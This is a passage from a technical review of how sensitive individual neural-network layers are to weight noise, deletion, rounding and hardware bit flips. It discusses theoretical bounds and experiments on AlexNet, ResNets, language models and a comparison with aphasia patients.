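3. Every output of W₂ is a weighted sum of those results. Its error is at most the error from step 1 times R, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W₂.
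4. The margin between two classes is the difference between two output scores. Its error is at most the error from step 3 times D, the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' rows in W₃.

For a perturbed layer with input z, anywhere before the last layer, their theorem says

change in margin ≤ ε × ‖z‖₁ × (the product of R over all later hidden layers) × D

For the last layer, the limit is 2ε‖z‖₁. No later layer multiplies the error, and the factor of 2 appears because the weight rows for both classes can change.

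As an example, take the input x = (1, 1) and these matrices:

- W₁ has rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), so its output is (1, 2).
- W₂ has rows (1, 1) and (3, −1), so its output is (3, 1).
- W₃ has rows (2, 0) and (−1, 1), so the scores are 6 and −2.

Here ‖x‖₁ is 2, R is 4 and D is 3 + 1 = 4. With ε = 0.01, the bound for the first layer is 0.01 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 0.32. The table compares the bound with the largest possible change in margin. The last column gives the standard deviation of the change when every weight in the layer receives random noise with standard deviation 0.01.

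| Perturbed layer | Bound | Largest possible change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.045 |

The bound ranks layer 1 as the most fragile, but layer 2 is more fragile under both the worst change and random noise. The bound overstates the damage from layer 1 because errors can cancel. If the first hidden unit rises by 0.01, the two units after it rise by 0.01 and 0.03. These changes have weights 3 and −1 in the margin, so their total effect is zero. The bound adds absolute values, which rules out this cancellation. It also uses the larger row sum of W₂, 4, for both rows, although the other row sums to only 2.

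Tsai and colleagues give conditions under which their bound is exact. Among other things, every row of W₂ must have the same absolute sum, and each weight of one class in W₃ must exceed the matching weight of the other class. A trained network is unlikely to meet such conditions in every layer.

### Why noise grows less than the signal

The bound assumes that each layer amplifies the error as much as it can, and this overestimate compounds with depth. Arora and colleagues computed several earlier generalization bounds for VGG-19, all built from products of layer norms. The smallest was about 10¹⁵, far larger than a bound based on the number of weights.

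One explanation for the gap is that trained layers amplify the signal more than random noise. Suppose a matrix acts on 100 numbers, stretching one direction by 10 and leaving the other 99 at their original length. Training tends to line up the signal with the strongly stretched directions, so a signal of length 1 comes out with length 10. Random noise of length 0.1 spreads over all 100 directions and grows only to about 0.14. The noise therefore falls from 10% of the signal before the layer to 1.4% after it. A norm-based bound would multiply the noise by 10 as well, leaving it at 10%.

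Later layers multiply the signal along with the error, so amplification alone can't make early layers more fragile under a relative perturbation. In the two-weight network, a 1% change to either weight had the same effect. An early layer is at a disadvantage only if the error grows faster than the signal, and in VGG-19 the error grew more slowly.

The other part of the explanation is the size of the error that the perturbed layer itself creates. Suppose a layer with weights W receives an input z, each of its units has n incoming weights, and random noise of relative size ε perturbs W. The typical error in the layer's output, as a fraction of that output, is

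ε / (μ√n), where μ = ‖Wz‖ / (‖W‖ ‖z‖)

The number μ measures how well a layer's weights align with its input. Arora and colleagues call the lowest μ over the training examples the layer cushion. A layer is therefore robust if its weights align well with its inputs or if each unit sums over many inputs, so that the random errors average out. In VGG-19, training raised the cushion most from the eighth layer on, where most of the weights are.

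The compression method gives a rough idea of how much precision each layer needs. For the first layer, it needed about 95% as many numbers as the layer has weights, but only 1 to 3% for the sampled layers from the ninth on. For the fourth and sixth layers, the estimate was over four times the number of weights, so compression failed there. These estimates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, but they are consistent with fragility lying in the early layers, though not necessarily the first.

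### Deleting connections in AlexNet

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the pattern on AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier with five convolutional layers. They set randomly chosen weights in one layer to zero and left the other layers unchanged. The intact network's five highest-scoring labels included the correct one for 79.1% of ImageNet photos, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

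Deleting half of the weights in the first convolutional layer left accuracy at 26.9%, compared with 60.7% for the second and at least 70.8% for each of the other three. Deleting more than 70% of the connections in one of the top layers reduced the network's performance by less than 30%, while the same deletion in the first layer brought it close to chance. Two of the fully connected layers lost less than 5% even with 80% of their weights deleted, but AlexNet's training had randomly switched off units in those layers, which prepares them for this kind of deletion.

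Deleting weights is a much harsher test than adding small noise. Setting a random 70% of a layer's weights to zero is a relative perturbation of about 84%, since the norm of the change is √0.7 times the norm of the original weights. It also weakens the layer's output on average, which random noise doesn't do.

Cheney and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's own weights, a relative perturbation of roughly 100%. Perturbing layers after the second convolution reduced performance by less than 6%, while perturbing lower layers generally did more damage. The 16-layer classifier VGG-16 behaved similarly, except that perturbing its second convolutional layer reduced performance by only 3.6%, so the damage doesn't fall steadily with depth even within one network. It also doesn't in the three-layer graph network, where the second layer is the least sensitive.

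Cheney and colleagues doubt that errors passing through later layers explain the whole pattern. If that were the full explanation, the damage should keep falling towards the top of the network, but it levelled off from the third convolution on. They suggest that higher layers receive redundant information, so a unit can lose many inputs and still respond correctly, whereas the first layer has only pixels to work with. The results of removing whole filters support this. Removing 30% of the first layer's filters reduced performance by over 70%, and removing half reduced it by over 95%, as though those filters depended on one another.

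A simpler partial explanation is the number of inputs per unit. According to Cheney and colleagues' weight counts, each unit has 363 incoming weights in the first convolution, 2,304 in the third and 9,216 in the first fully connected layer. If the weights fit their inputs equally well, the formula above predicts a relative error about 2.5 times as large in the first convolution as in the third. That is probably too little to explain the whole gap in accuracy, and the formula assumes random noise rather than deletion.

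### Skip connections

Lagzi (2018), in *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics*, works out what a skip connection does to an error. Each block only adds to the running total, so an error in the total passes to the next block unchanged, and that block's response to it comes on top. After several blocks, the error is

(I + M₁)(I + M₂)(I + M₃) … × original error

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and each M describes how strongly one later block responds to a change in its input. In a plain network, I is missing. If each of ten later layers responds with a tenth of the error it receives, a plain network shrinks the error by a factor of ten billion. With skip connections, the error survives and could grow to 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6 times its original size. So the skip connection that keeps the signal intact also carries a block's damage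 to the end of the network.

Lagzi trained 15-layer networks with 1,064 units per layer on handwritten digits and calculated the determinant of this product, which measures how much it expands volumes. The determinant was orders of magnitude larger for an error entering at layer 4 than at layer 10, and Lagzi concludes that the network greatly amplifies early errors. But the determinant exaggerates the difference, because stretching every direction by 1% in 1,064 dimensions multiplies the volume by about 40,000. The analysis also considers errors in a layer's output rather than in its weights.

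Another of Lagzi's results better explains why late blocks are robust. In the network with separate weights for each layer, the blocks from the fourth layer on added nearly the same numbers for every image, so they no longer helped distinguish one digit from another. When Lagzi removed such layers during training, the network shrank from 15 layers to 3 and its error stayed about the same, 1.7% compared with 1.8%. Damage to an early block, by contrast, disturbs the part of the network that still distinguishes the images.

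In larger ResNets, the critical blocks tend to be the first in each stage, so fragility doesn't simply decrease with depth. This fits the same analysis, because the skip connections in those blocks are learned and don't pass the input on unchanged.

### Normalization

In a transformer, a normalization layer typically divides a token's list of numbers by their root mean square. This corrects an error that scales the whole list equally, and normalization does little harm when an error is small. But a large error in one number changes the scale of all the others. For example, the list (1, −1, 1, −1) has a root mean square of 1. Adding 0.1 to the first number causes normalization to shrink the other three by about 2.5%. Adding 100 instead shrinks them to about 2% of their original size, and the later layers lose nearly all the information they carried.

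*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2025) found this effect in the language models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B by flipping bits in the results of matrix multiplications to simulate hardware faults. The most sensitive matrices were the attention output matrix W_O and the second MLP matrix, which reduces the vector's dimension. Both add their output to the residual stream, which is then normalized. Faults in the query and key matrices did less damage because softmax keeps the attention weights between 0 and 1.

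Changes in the scale of the weights can also be destructive, despite normalization. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the weights of three language models into clusters, each with a single shared value, and replaces those values with random ones in the same rank order. It starts with the deepest blocks, because early ones are usually more sensitive. When the replacement didn't preserve the mean and variance of the weights, changing two blocks raised perplexity more than 100,000-fold in all three models. A shift that affects a whole matrix doesn't average out the way independent noise does, so a block's position offers little protection.

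### Width, difficulty and the last layer

Wider layers should be more robust to random noise, because each unit sums over more inputs. In the clustering experiment, larger models tolerated the changes better, and one proposed explanation is that their wider layers had more capacity to absorb errors. But width doesn't protect every layer against every fault. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) simulated 5,000 random hardware faults in each of several language models. In the Llama 3.2 family, the first layer became much more sensitive as the models grew, while later layers tended to be more robust. GPT2-large had a markedly higher overall error rate than the smaller GPT2, and its vulnerable layers were more widely spread. A flipped bit can produce one huge error, which averaging over many inputs does little to reduce.

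Where fragility sits also depends on how hard the task is. Lagzi's digit network needed only 3 of its 15 layers, which is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found when they reset layers in networks that are large for their task. A harder task makes more layers necessary, which should spread fragility through the network.

No later layer can amplify or correct an error in the last layer, so the error directly changes the scores. In the fault simulations, the output layer of the language models was more vulnerable than the other components, and the normalization layers were among the most robust. An error in the output layer can raise the score of one wrong token above all the others, which is enough to change the text.

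### Fragile blocks in transformers

Studies of transformers disagree about which blocks are most fragile. The test closest to the standard one is in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026). The paper adds Gaussian noise to 13 of the 30 blocks in the language model SmolLM2-135M, one block at a time. The noise has half the standard deviation of the block's own weights, which is a relative perturbation of about 50%. Without noise, the model's perplexity was 22.6.

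| Perturbed block | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 38.6 | 54.7 | 27.3 | 21.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 4,323 |

| Perturbed block | 14 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 27 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.4 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 1,289 |

Blocks 11 and 29 stand out, one about a third of the way through the model and the other at the very end, and amplification would not predict either. Wietrzykowski also concludes that blocks 14 and 17 are "anti-layers" that make the model worse, because adding noise to them lowered perplexity. The evidence for this is thin, since he measured perplexity on only ten sentences, and improvements of a few points could easily come from the choice of sentences or the particular noise. The damage from noise in blocks 11 and 29 is far too large to explain that way.

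Wietrzykowski also replaced each block's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights. Block 11 was again by far the most fragile. Blocks 0 and 29, the first and last, both showed a change of exactly 0.0%, probably because each has only one neighbour and the test left its weights unchanged. He labels block 29 redundant, although adding noise to it multiplied perplexity by 57.

The fault studies found two other patterns. Xie and colleagues injected errors into every matrix product of one block at a time and found earlier blocks somewhat more vulnerable. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped a single bit in the activations of one block and found the opposite. In all three of their models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, accuracy was similar for faults in the early and middle blocks but lower for faults in the last three or four. The gap was small.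 On a set of science questions, Phi scored 81.3% to 82.2% with faults in any of its first 29 blocks, 80.2% to 80.4% with faults in any of the last three, and 85.2% without faults.

Differences in experimental design probably explain much of this disagreement. Xie and colleagues injected errors while the model was reading the prompt. An error in an early block can then spread through attention to many tokens, and the model stores the damaged keys and values for later use. Huang and colleagues injected their fault while the model processed only the prompt's final token, after it had stored intact keys and values for the earlier tokens. Later blocks could use these, so an early error had a good chance of fading, while an error in one of the last blocks affected the answer almost directly. Xie and colleagues also found that errors did more damage while the model was reading the prompt than during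 later steps.

Where fragility sits may also depend on the model. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave five language models text with typos and similar errors and tracked how far the internal signals moved from those for clean text. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B the difference spiked and then shrank, while in Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B it grew towards the last layers. The study changed the text, not the weights, but a network that suppresses one kind of disturbance in its later layers may also suppress the other.

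In the same study, the layers where activations differed most tended not to be those where restoring the clean activations corrected the prediction (rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88 in the two models that allowed the comparison). A large change in a layer's activations is therefore poor evidence that the layer is responsible for a wrong answer.

### Fragile matrices within a block

Studies agree more about individual matrices than about blocks. Huang and colleagues found that faults in the last block did the most harm in the MLP matrix that shortens the vector. Such a fault lowered Phi's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. Faults in the matrices that lengthen the vector did the least harm. Huang and colleagues argue that lengthening spreads an error over many numbers, while shortening concentrates it. This doesn't explain why Xie and colleagues also found the attention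 output matrix W_O very sensitive, since W_O leaves the vector's length unchanged. Both sensitive matrices write directly to the residual stream, so that direct connection and normalization are more likely common causes.

Liu (2026), in *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, compared the same two matrices using small random noise. The model was a language model with 300 million weights and 20 blocks. Its MLPs multiply the outputs of two expanding matrices together before a third matrix shrinks the result. Liu added Gaussian noise to the numbers entering either W_O or the shrinking MLP matrix, in all 20 blocks at once, and scaled it to the spread of each number. These are the average increases in loss over three versions of the model:

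| Relative noise | Inputs to W_O | Inputs to the shrinking MLP matrix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0049 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0073 | 0.020 | 2.7 |

The shrinking matrix was 2.7 times as sensitive at both sizes, and the curves for the three versions nearly coincided. Liu says the loss grows almost in proportion to the noise for W_O and faster for the MLP matrix, and links this difference to the multiplication inside the MLP. But the published averages roughly quadruple in both columns when the noise doubles, as expected near a minimum. The noise is also added after the multiplication, so the multiplication can't amplify it. Liu acknowledges that the sweep doesn't establish the multiplication as the cause.

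Liu's experiment perturbs the inputs to a matrix, not its weights, and the same model is far more sensitive to rounded inputs than to rounded weights. Rounding all its weights to 4 bits raised perplexity only from 23.7 to 24.3. Rounding the signals entering each matrix to 4 bits as well raised it to 1,727. Leaving the shrinking MLP matrix and its inputs unrounded reduced this to 719, while doing the same for W_O reduced it only to 1,623. The order is the same as in the noise sweep, but it is little evidence of which weights need precision.

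The difference between rounding weights and introducing errors into the signal may also explain an apparent conflict with HosseinpourFardi and colleagues, who rounded weights and found that GPT-2's expanding MLP matrix needs more bits than the shrinking one. Each output of the expanding matrix sums over 768 inputs, while each output of the shrinking matrix sums over 3,072. By the formula for random weight noise, the shrinking matrix would create half the relative error if both matrices fitted their inputs equally well. An error in the shrinking matrix's output isn't averaged this way and goes directly into the residual stream, so the same matrix can be robust to rounded weights but fragile to errors in the signal.

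## What layer sensitivity shows that final accuracy does not

Two networks can be almost equally accurate and still differ in fragility, as the graph networks trained with different weight penalties did. That difference was small, but it can be much larger between networks that have learned tasks of different difficulty.

### Easy and hard tasks

In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to tell two classes of images apart. They chose an easy pair and a hard pair of classes based on how alike the images look. For handwritten digits, the easy pair was 0 and 7, and the hard pair was 7 and 9. They did the same with pictures of clothing. Every digit network classified more than 98% of test images correctly. They then changed the weights throughout each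 network without retraining it.

Adding random noise of the same size to every weight lowered accuracy at much lower noise levels in the hard-task networks. Because the noise was not scaled to the weights, differences in weight size could explain part of the gap. On digits, the easy-task network was more robust even though its weights were smaller, which made the noise larger relative to them. On clothing, the easy-task network had larger weights, which may have contributed to its robustness.

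The gap widened when Jankowski and colleagues replaced every weight by its sign, +1 or −1. A network that distinguished the digits 0 and 3 lost very little accuracy, but one that distinguished 1 and 7 fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. This can happen because small weights then count as much as large ones. For example, a unit with weights 3, −0.1 and −0.1 and three inputs of 1 outputs 2.8, but with only the signs it outputs 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

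The same example helps explain two odder results. Removing the smallest weights before taking signs took the hard-task network from near chance to high accuracy. In the example, this gives an output of 1, which is positive again. Flipping the signs of some of the smallest weights also improved the sign-only networks. In the example, flipping one small weight gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Adding moderate random noise before taking signs has a similar effect, since it mostly flips the signs of weights close to zero. Jankowski and colleagues warn that these gains don't make the small weights important. The flips only cancel some of the harm that taking signs did.

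Shuffling the weights without changing any connection's sign left the easy-task networks with most of their accuracy, while the hard-task networks lost much more. Shuffling that also changed signs reduced accuracy to chance on both tasks. So the easy-task networks needed the right signs but only roughly the right sizes.

Across all pairs of digits, the accuracy lost to taking signs correlated closely (0.96) with the accuracy lost to shuffling. But Jankowski and colleagues define a task's difficulty by how much accuracy such damage removes, so this correlation between two kinds of damage can't confirm that difficulty causes fragility. The independent evidence for that comes from the four pairs they chose by appearance, two for each data set.

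All of these tests changed both layers of the network at once. The comparison between layers used DistilBERT, a six-block language model trained to find names in text. Each test damaged one of six parts: the position embedding, two linear layers in the first block, two in the last block, or the output layer. The early parts were the most sensitive to damage, while the later ones kept their performance with only the signs of their weights. Shuffling weights without regard to sign, which had reduced the small networks to guessing, left DistilBERT working reasonably well, probably because its skip connections carried the signal past the damage. This experiment used only one task, so it doesn't show whether a harder task would make a different layer fragile.

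### When accuracy stops changing during training

Accuracy can also level off early in training while other properties of the network continue to change. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for such changes in OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model whose developers published many versions saved during training. He used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations of one layer. The probe had to distinguish morally charged sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman".

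The average probe accuracy across the layers was 94.2% at training step 4,000 and 95.3% at step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson also added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that pushed a probe's accuracy below 60%. That amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7 over the same steps, so the model seems to store the property much less robustly at the later step, a change that the accuracy figures don't show.

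The decline nearly disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size before adding noise. The tolerance was then 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000, so the original decline mostly reflected a change in the size of the activations. Differences between layers shrank as well. Without rescaling, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones at the end of the period, but their activations were also about eight times larger. With rescaling, the ratio stayed near two. Absolute perturbations cause the same problem for weights.

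One difference remained after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson trained the model further from step 1,000 on three texts: fables and fairy tales, short repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and a non-moral control text by Darwin. Probes on the three resulting models reached peak accuracies of 74%, 75% and 75%. The model trained on repeated statements had the lowest noise tolerance, 1.37 on the corrected scale compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% confidence interval for its difference from the fables model was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero. Reblitz-Richardson leaves repeated training runs to later work.

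This noise acts on a copy of the activations that only the probe reads, so it doesn't change the model's weights or output. A fragile probe in some layer therefore doesn't imply that the layer's weights are fragile.

### What a damaged model gets wrong

A loss or an accuracy score adds up mistakes of every kind. Chen and colleagues found that a language model's coding, mathematics and safety can break down at different noise levels. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) sorted individual mistakes by kind. They used LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images and has a language part with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The model had to name the object in each of 175 pictures from the Philadelphia Naming Test, which clinicians use with people who have aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke.

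The experiment perturbed one layer at a time. Each test selected between 10% and 100% of the layer's units and multiplied each of their weights by 1 plus random noise, with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Combining 40 layers, ten shares of units and ten noise levels gave 4,000 settings. Each setting was run with 50 random seeds on 185 pictures, including ten for warming up, for a total of 37 million naming attempts.

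Even the weakest noise changed the selected weights by about 110% of their own norm. The normal distribution implies that the noise reverses the sign of about 18% of the selected weights at the lowest level and 31% at the highest. It also affects large weights as often as small ones. The results therefore describe heavily damaged layers and may not predict the effect of a 1% perturbation.

A classifier that agreed with human experts on 89% of items sorted the answers into eight categories. The table gives an example of each for a picture of a cat. Flatness is the geometric mean of the model's ten highest probabilities for its first word, divided by their ordinary mean. Ten equal probabilities give 1, while one of 0.91 and nine of 0.01 give 0.16. The last column is the correlation with patients, discussed below.

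| Answer | Example | Flatness | Correlation with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | cat | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning | dog | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Related in meaning and sound | rat | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | chair | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Related in sound only | mat | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| No response | – | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Invented word, similar sound | cag | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Invented word, no resemblance | blorf | 0.83 | 0.08 |

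Two damaged layers can differ in the kind of mistake they cause, as well as in the number. Damage to the first six layers did the most harm. With this damage, averaged over all settings, the model named about 25% of the pictures correctly, gave no response to about 55% and invented an unrelated word for about 15%. After damage to the last layer, it named about 80% correctly and gave no response to about 5%. Damage to layers 10 to 25 produced the widest mixture of mistakes.

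Much of this difference may come from severity, however. Yang and colleagues also grouped the results by how flat the probabilities were, separately for early, middle and late layers, and found the same sequence at all three depths. When the probabilities were sharply peaked, most answers were correct. As they flattened, mistakes related in meaning to the correct answer appeared, and when they were very flat, the model mostly gave no response or invented words. A weak perturbation of an early layer could therefore produce much the same mistakes as a strong perturbation of a late one. The layer determined how much a given amount of noise flattened the probabilities, and that flatness largely determined the type of mistake.

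### The comparison with aphasia patients

Yang and colleagues compared the model with 88 people who had long-term aphasia after a stroke. For each type of answer, they correlated how often patients gave it for each picture with how often the damaged model did. They were testing a theory that people produce a word in two stages, first choosing it by meaning and then assembling its sounds. Because LLaVA produces text and has no stage that assembles sounds, they predicted that its mistakes would match patients' mistakes of meaning but not two kinds of mistake that depend on sound.

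Six categories correlated significantly and the two in question did not, as predicted. Pictures that patients found hard, such as the stethoscope and the microscope, tended to be hard for the model too. For correct answers, the correlation was 0.13 before any damage and rose to between 0.50 and 0.55 under moderate to strong noise, so the damage made the model's order of difficulty more like the patients'. A correlation of 0.50 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between pictures.

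The evidence for two stages is weaker. The 95% interval is 0.17 to 0.46 for answers related in meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for answers related only in sound. Because the intervals overlap, a significant result for one and not the other is poor evidence that the two differ. In the theory, invented words that resemble the target also depend on sound, yet they correlated at 0.35. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction for that category, so either result would have fit the theory.

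The model also made different mistakes from the patients. Leaving aside non-responses, the model's most common mistake on a picture never matched the patients'. On 36 pictures, patients most often invented a similar-sounding word, whereas the model usually gave no response or a word related in meaning. Two systems can find the same items hard for different reasons, and Yang and colleagues make a similar point about the invented words. The study also found no sign that the best-fitting noise decreased as patients recovered.

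A more serious problem appears in the supplement, where Yang and colleagues repeated the test on four models with 7 billion weights, using different software. Correct answers still correlated with patients' at 0.21 to 0.27, but only one or two of the eight categories reached significance in each model. The original LLaVA did equally poorly in the second software. Its mistakes also changed, from mostly giving no response to mostly giving unrelated words, as the smaller models did.

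The pattern across categories therefore depends on how the software runs the model, or on how the two analyses combined their results. Yang and colleagues say that they can't attribute it to model size, but they contradict this in their list of limitations, where they still say that a model of 13 billion weights is necessary. The link between difficulty for patients and difficulty for damaged models held up better, since it appeared in all five models. Researchers would have to reproduce the types of mistake in the second software before treating them as a property of LLaVA's layers.

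### Random faults in hardware

Weights also get damaged outside experiments. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and some analogue chips add noise to every weight they use. Yvinec and colleagues protected only the most important layers of an image classifier against flipped bits and kept nearly all of its accuracy. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) rank the individual bits of a network's weights instead of its layers in *FKeras*.

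Their main example is a chip for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which compresses data from a detector in 25 billionths of a second. Its network has two layers and about 2,000 weights of 6 bits each, and the chip operates in radiation about a thousand times as strong as in space. The standard protection stores three copies of each weight and takes a majority vote, which adds 200% overhead for the weights it protects. If only a fifth of the weights needed protection, the overhead would fall to about 40%.

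To choose which weights to protect, the FKeras software ranks the most significant bits of all the weights by a score based on the Hessian. It then does the same for the next bit, and so on. In a 6-bit weight, the top bit changes the value far more than the bottom one. In tests with simulated faults, this order found harmful bits much faster than random sampling. Weng and colleagues also found large differences in fault tolerance among several networks designed for the same chip. A smaller, less accurate network had more sensitive bits than a larger, more accurate one, perhaps because it had fewer spare weights.

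These rankings assume that faults occur at random. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip could do far more damage with the same number of flips.

Tests of larger models need enough repetitions to distinguish a fragile layer from chance variation. Howard (2025), in *GoldenTransformer*, flipped single bits in the first ten layers of GPT-2, one layer at a time, with 30 random trials per layer, and measured perplexity on 100 short Wikipedia texts. Only layer 7, counting from zero, had a statistically significant rise in perplexity.

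A positive result in one layer out of ten could easily be chance. At the 95% confidence level, each layer has a 5% probability of a false alarm, so ten independent tests give at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only a rise in perplexity counts, the probability is 2.5% for each layer and about 22% overall. These figures are approximate because the tests used the same texts and seeds, so they weren't fully independent. A stricter threshold of 0.5% for each layer would keep the overall risk below 5%. Better still, Howard could retest layer 7 with new seeds and text.

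The size of the faults also makes a real effect unlikely. Howard flipped bits only in the mantissa, which holds a stored number's digits, and not in the exponent, which sets its scale. Such a flip changes a weight by at most half its value. If each trial changed a single weight among the millions in a layer, the perplexity should hardly change. Howard concludes that the faults had no significant impact overall.

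In a second experiment, adding random noise to DistilBERT reportedly caused a significant drop in accuracy for all ten layers tested. DistilBERT has only six blocks, so it is unclear what the ten layers were. The evaluation used 50 film reviews, so each review accounted for two percentage points of accuracy.

### Retraining only the noisy layers

Engineers often retrain a network with simulated noise in its weights so that it stays accurate on chips with analogue noise. This takes a long time, and many layers barely change. Nair and Bunandar (2023), in *Sensitivity-Aware Finetuning for Accuracy Recovery on Deep Learning Hardware*, retrained only the layers most affected by noise. They fed each layer the input it would receive in the noise-free network, once with noisy weights and once without, and took the standard deviation of the difference between the two outputs. A single pass through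 the network gives this score for every layer.

The table shows results for random noise of fixed size added to the weights. The scores are percentages on each model's own test.

| Model | Layers retrained | No noise | Noise, no retraining | All layers retrained | Noisiest layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 10 of 54 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| MobileNet v3 | 15 of 64 | 74.0 | 70.9 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
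| BERT base | 20 of 73 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 74.2 |

Nair and Bunandar recovered nearly as much accuracy by retraining selected layers as by retraining all of them, and it was eight times as fast for ResNet50, five times as fast for MobileNet and twice as fast for BERT. In the image models, the first and last layers had high sensitivity scores. In BERT, sensitivity was spread over many layers, so they had to retrain a larger share.

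The choice of layers mattered. When Nair and Bunandar selected layers by KL divergence instead, ResNet50 reached only 69.4%, which is worse than not retraining at all. But they didn't compare their choice with a random selection of layers or with a direct test of each layer. Their score measures the error a layer creates, but not how later layers change it. They also don't divide the score by the size of the layer's output, so a layer with large outputs can have a high score even if its relative error is small.

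### Sensitive and responsible

A layer can be sensitive without causing a failure, and changing one layer can repair damage in another. The success of retraining noisy layers therefore doesn't mean that the most sensitive layer is always the right one to fix. In the network f = w₁w₂x, with both weights and the input equal to 1, the output is 1. If a fault changes w₂ to 2, the output becomes 2. Adding 0.01 to w₁ in the faulty network then changes the output by 0.02, while adding 0.01 to w₂ changes it by only 0.01, so a test of absolute sensitivity would rank the undamaged weight first. Halving w₁ would also restore the correct output, although the fault is in w₂.

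Labiosa and colleagues tested the idea with mathematics problems that they had corrupted with typing mistakes, scanning errors, stray spaces, wrong capitals, speech-like errors and words that sound alike. They located the failures of several language models in three ways:

- Sensitivity is how far a layer's activations moved between the clean and the corrupted text.
- Causality is the share of failed answers that became correct when they replaced one layer's activations with those from the clean text.
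- Repair is the change in accuracy on corrupted problems after they trained small added matrices, called adapters, in five neighbouring layers.

The errors were in the text, so this sensitivity differs from the layer sensitivity that the direct test measures. The adapters do effectively change the weights, but training determines the direction of the change.

Activations moved most in the early layers of Phi-3.5 and the late layers of Llama-3. Replacing them worked best early in both models, between layers 1 and 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3. The table shows how much the adapters changed accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six kinds of error and three training runs.

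| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 | −5.3 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 |

Adapters did best in the last layers of both models, where replacing activations had helped least. The gains were tiny, so this ranking shows where adapters do the least harm more than where they repair the model. No layer came first by all three methods, but a different pair of methods agreed in each model. In Llama-3, activations moved most in the late layers, where adapters also did best. In Phi-3.5, sensitivity and causality were both highest in the early layers.

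Labiosa and colleagues say that the layers flagged by the diagnostics were the worst places for adapters, but in Phi-3.5 the worst place was layers 10 to 14, just beyond the causal layers, and in Llama-3 the layers with the largest movement were among the best. The correlation of −0.88 between sensitivity and causality in Phi-3.5 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of both as highest in early layers. Neighbouring layers behave so alike that each correlation rests on only about three to five independent points.

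The clearest failure of a diagnostic came from Qwen2.5-7B, where Labiosa and colleagues used the gradients and the structure of the weight matrices to predict that adapters would work best in layers 8 to 11. Those layers were the worst choice, and adapters there lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The gradient is a common proxy for layer sensitivity, but here neither a high nor a low value identified a good place for repair.

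Their explanation is that an adapter changes the signal for every input, including clean ones, so all later layers have to process a signal they weren't trained on. When they measured activations on clean text, those before the adapted layers stayed identical, those after them changed, and the total change was largest for adapters in the earliest layers. Replacing activations has no such side effect, because it inserts exactly the signal the later layers were trained on. Restoring the original signal can therefore work well at a layer where learning a correction works poorly.

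The explanation fits less well for short answers. On multiple-choice questions, the harm almost disappeared, and the only reliable loss was 1.8 points, in layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that the damage builds up as a model writes a long solution, but they haven't tested answers of intermediate length. They had earlier gotten a misleading result because their evaluation cut solutions off after 100 tokens and scored unfinished ones as empty. Under that limit, adapters in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapters lowered it by 3.5 points.

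To find which layer's damaged weights degrade a network most, one can restore the original weights of one layer at a time and measure how much the network improves. *ScaleBITS* does this for rounded models. The layer whose restoration helps most is then the best one to store at higher precision, even if another layer was more sensitive to noise added to the intact network.
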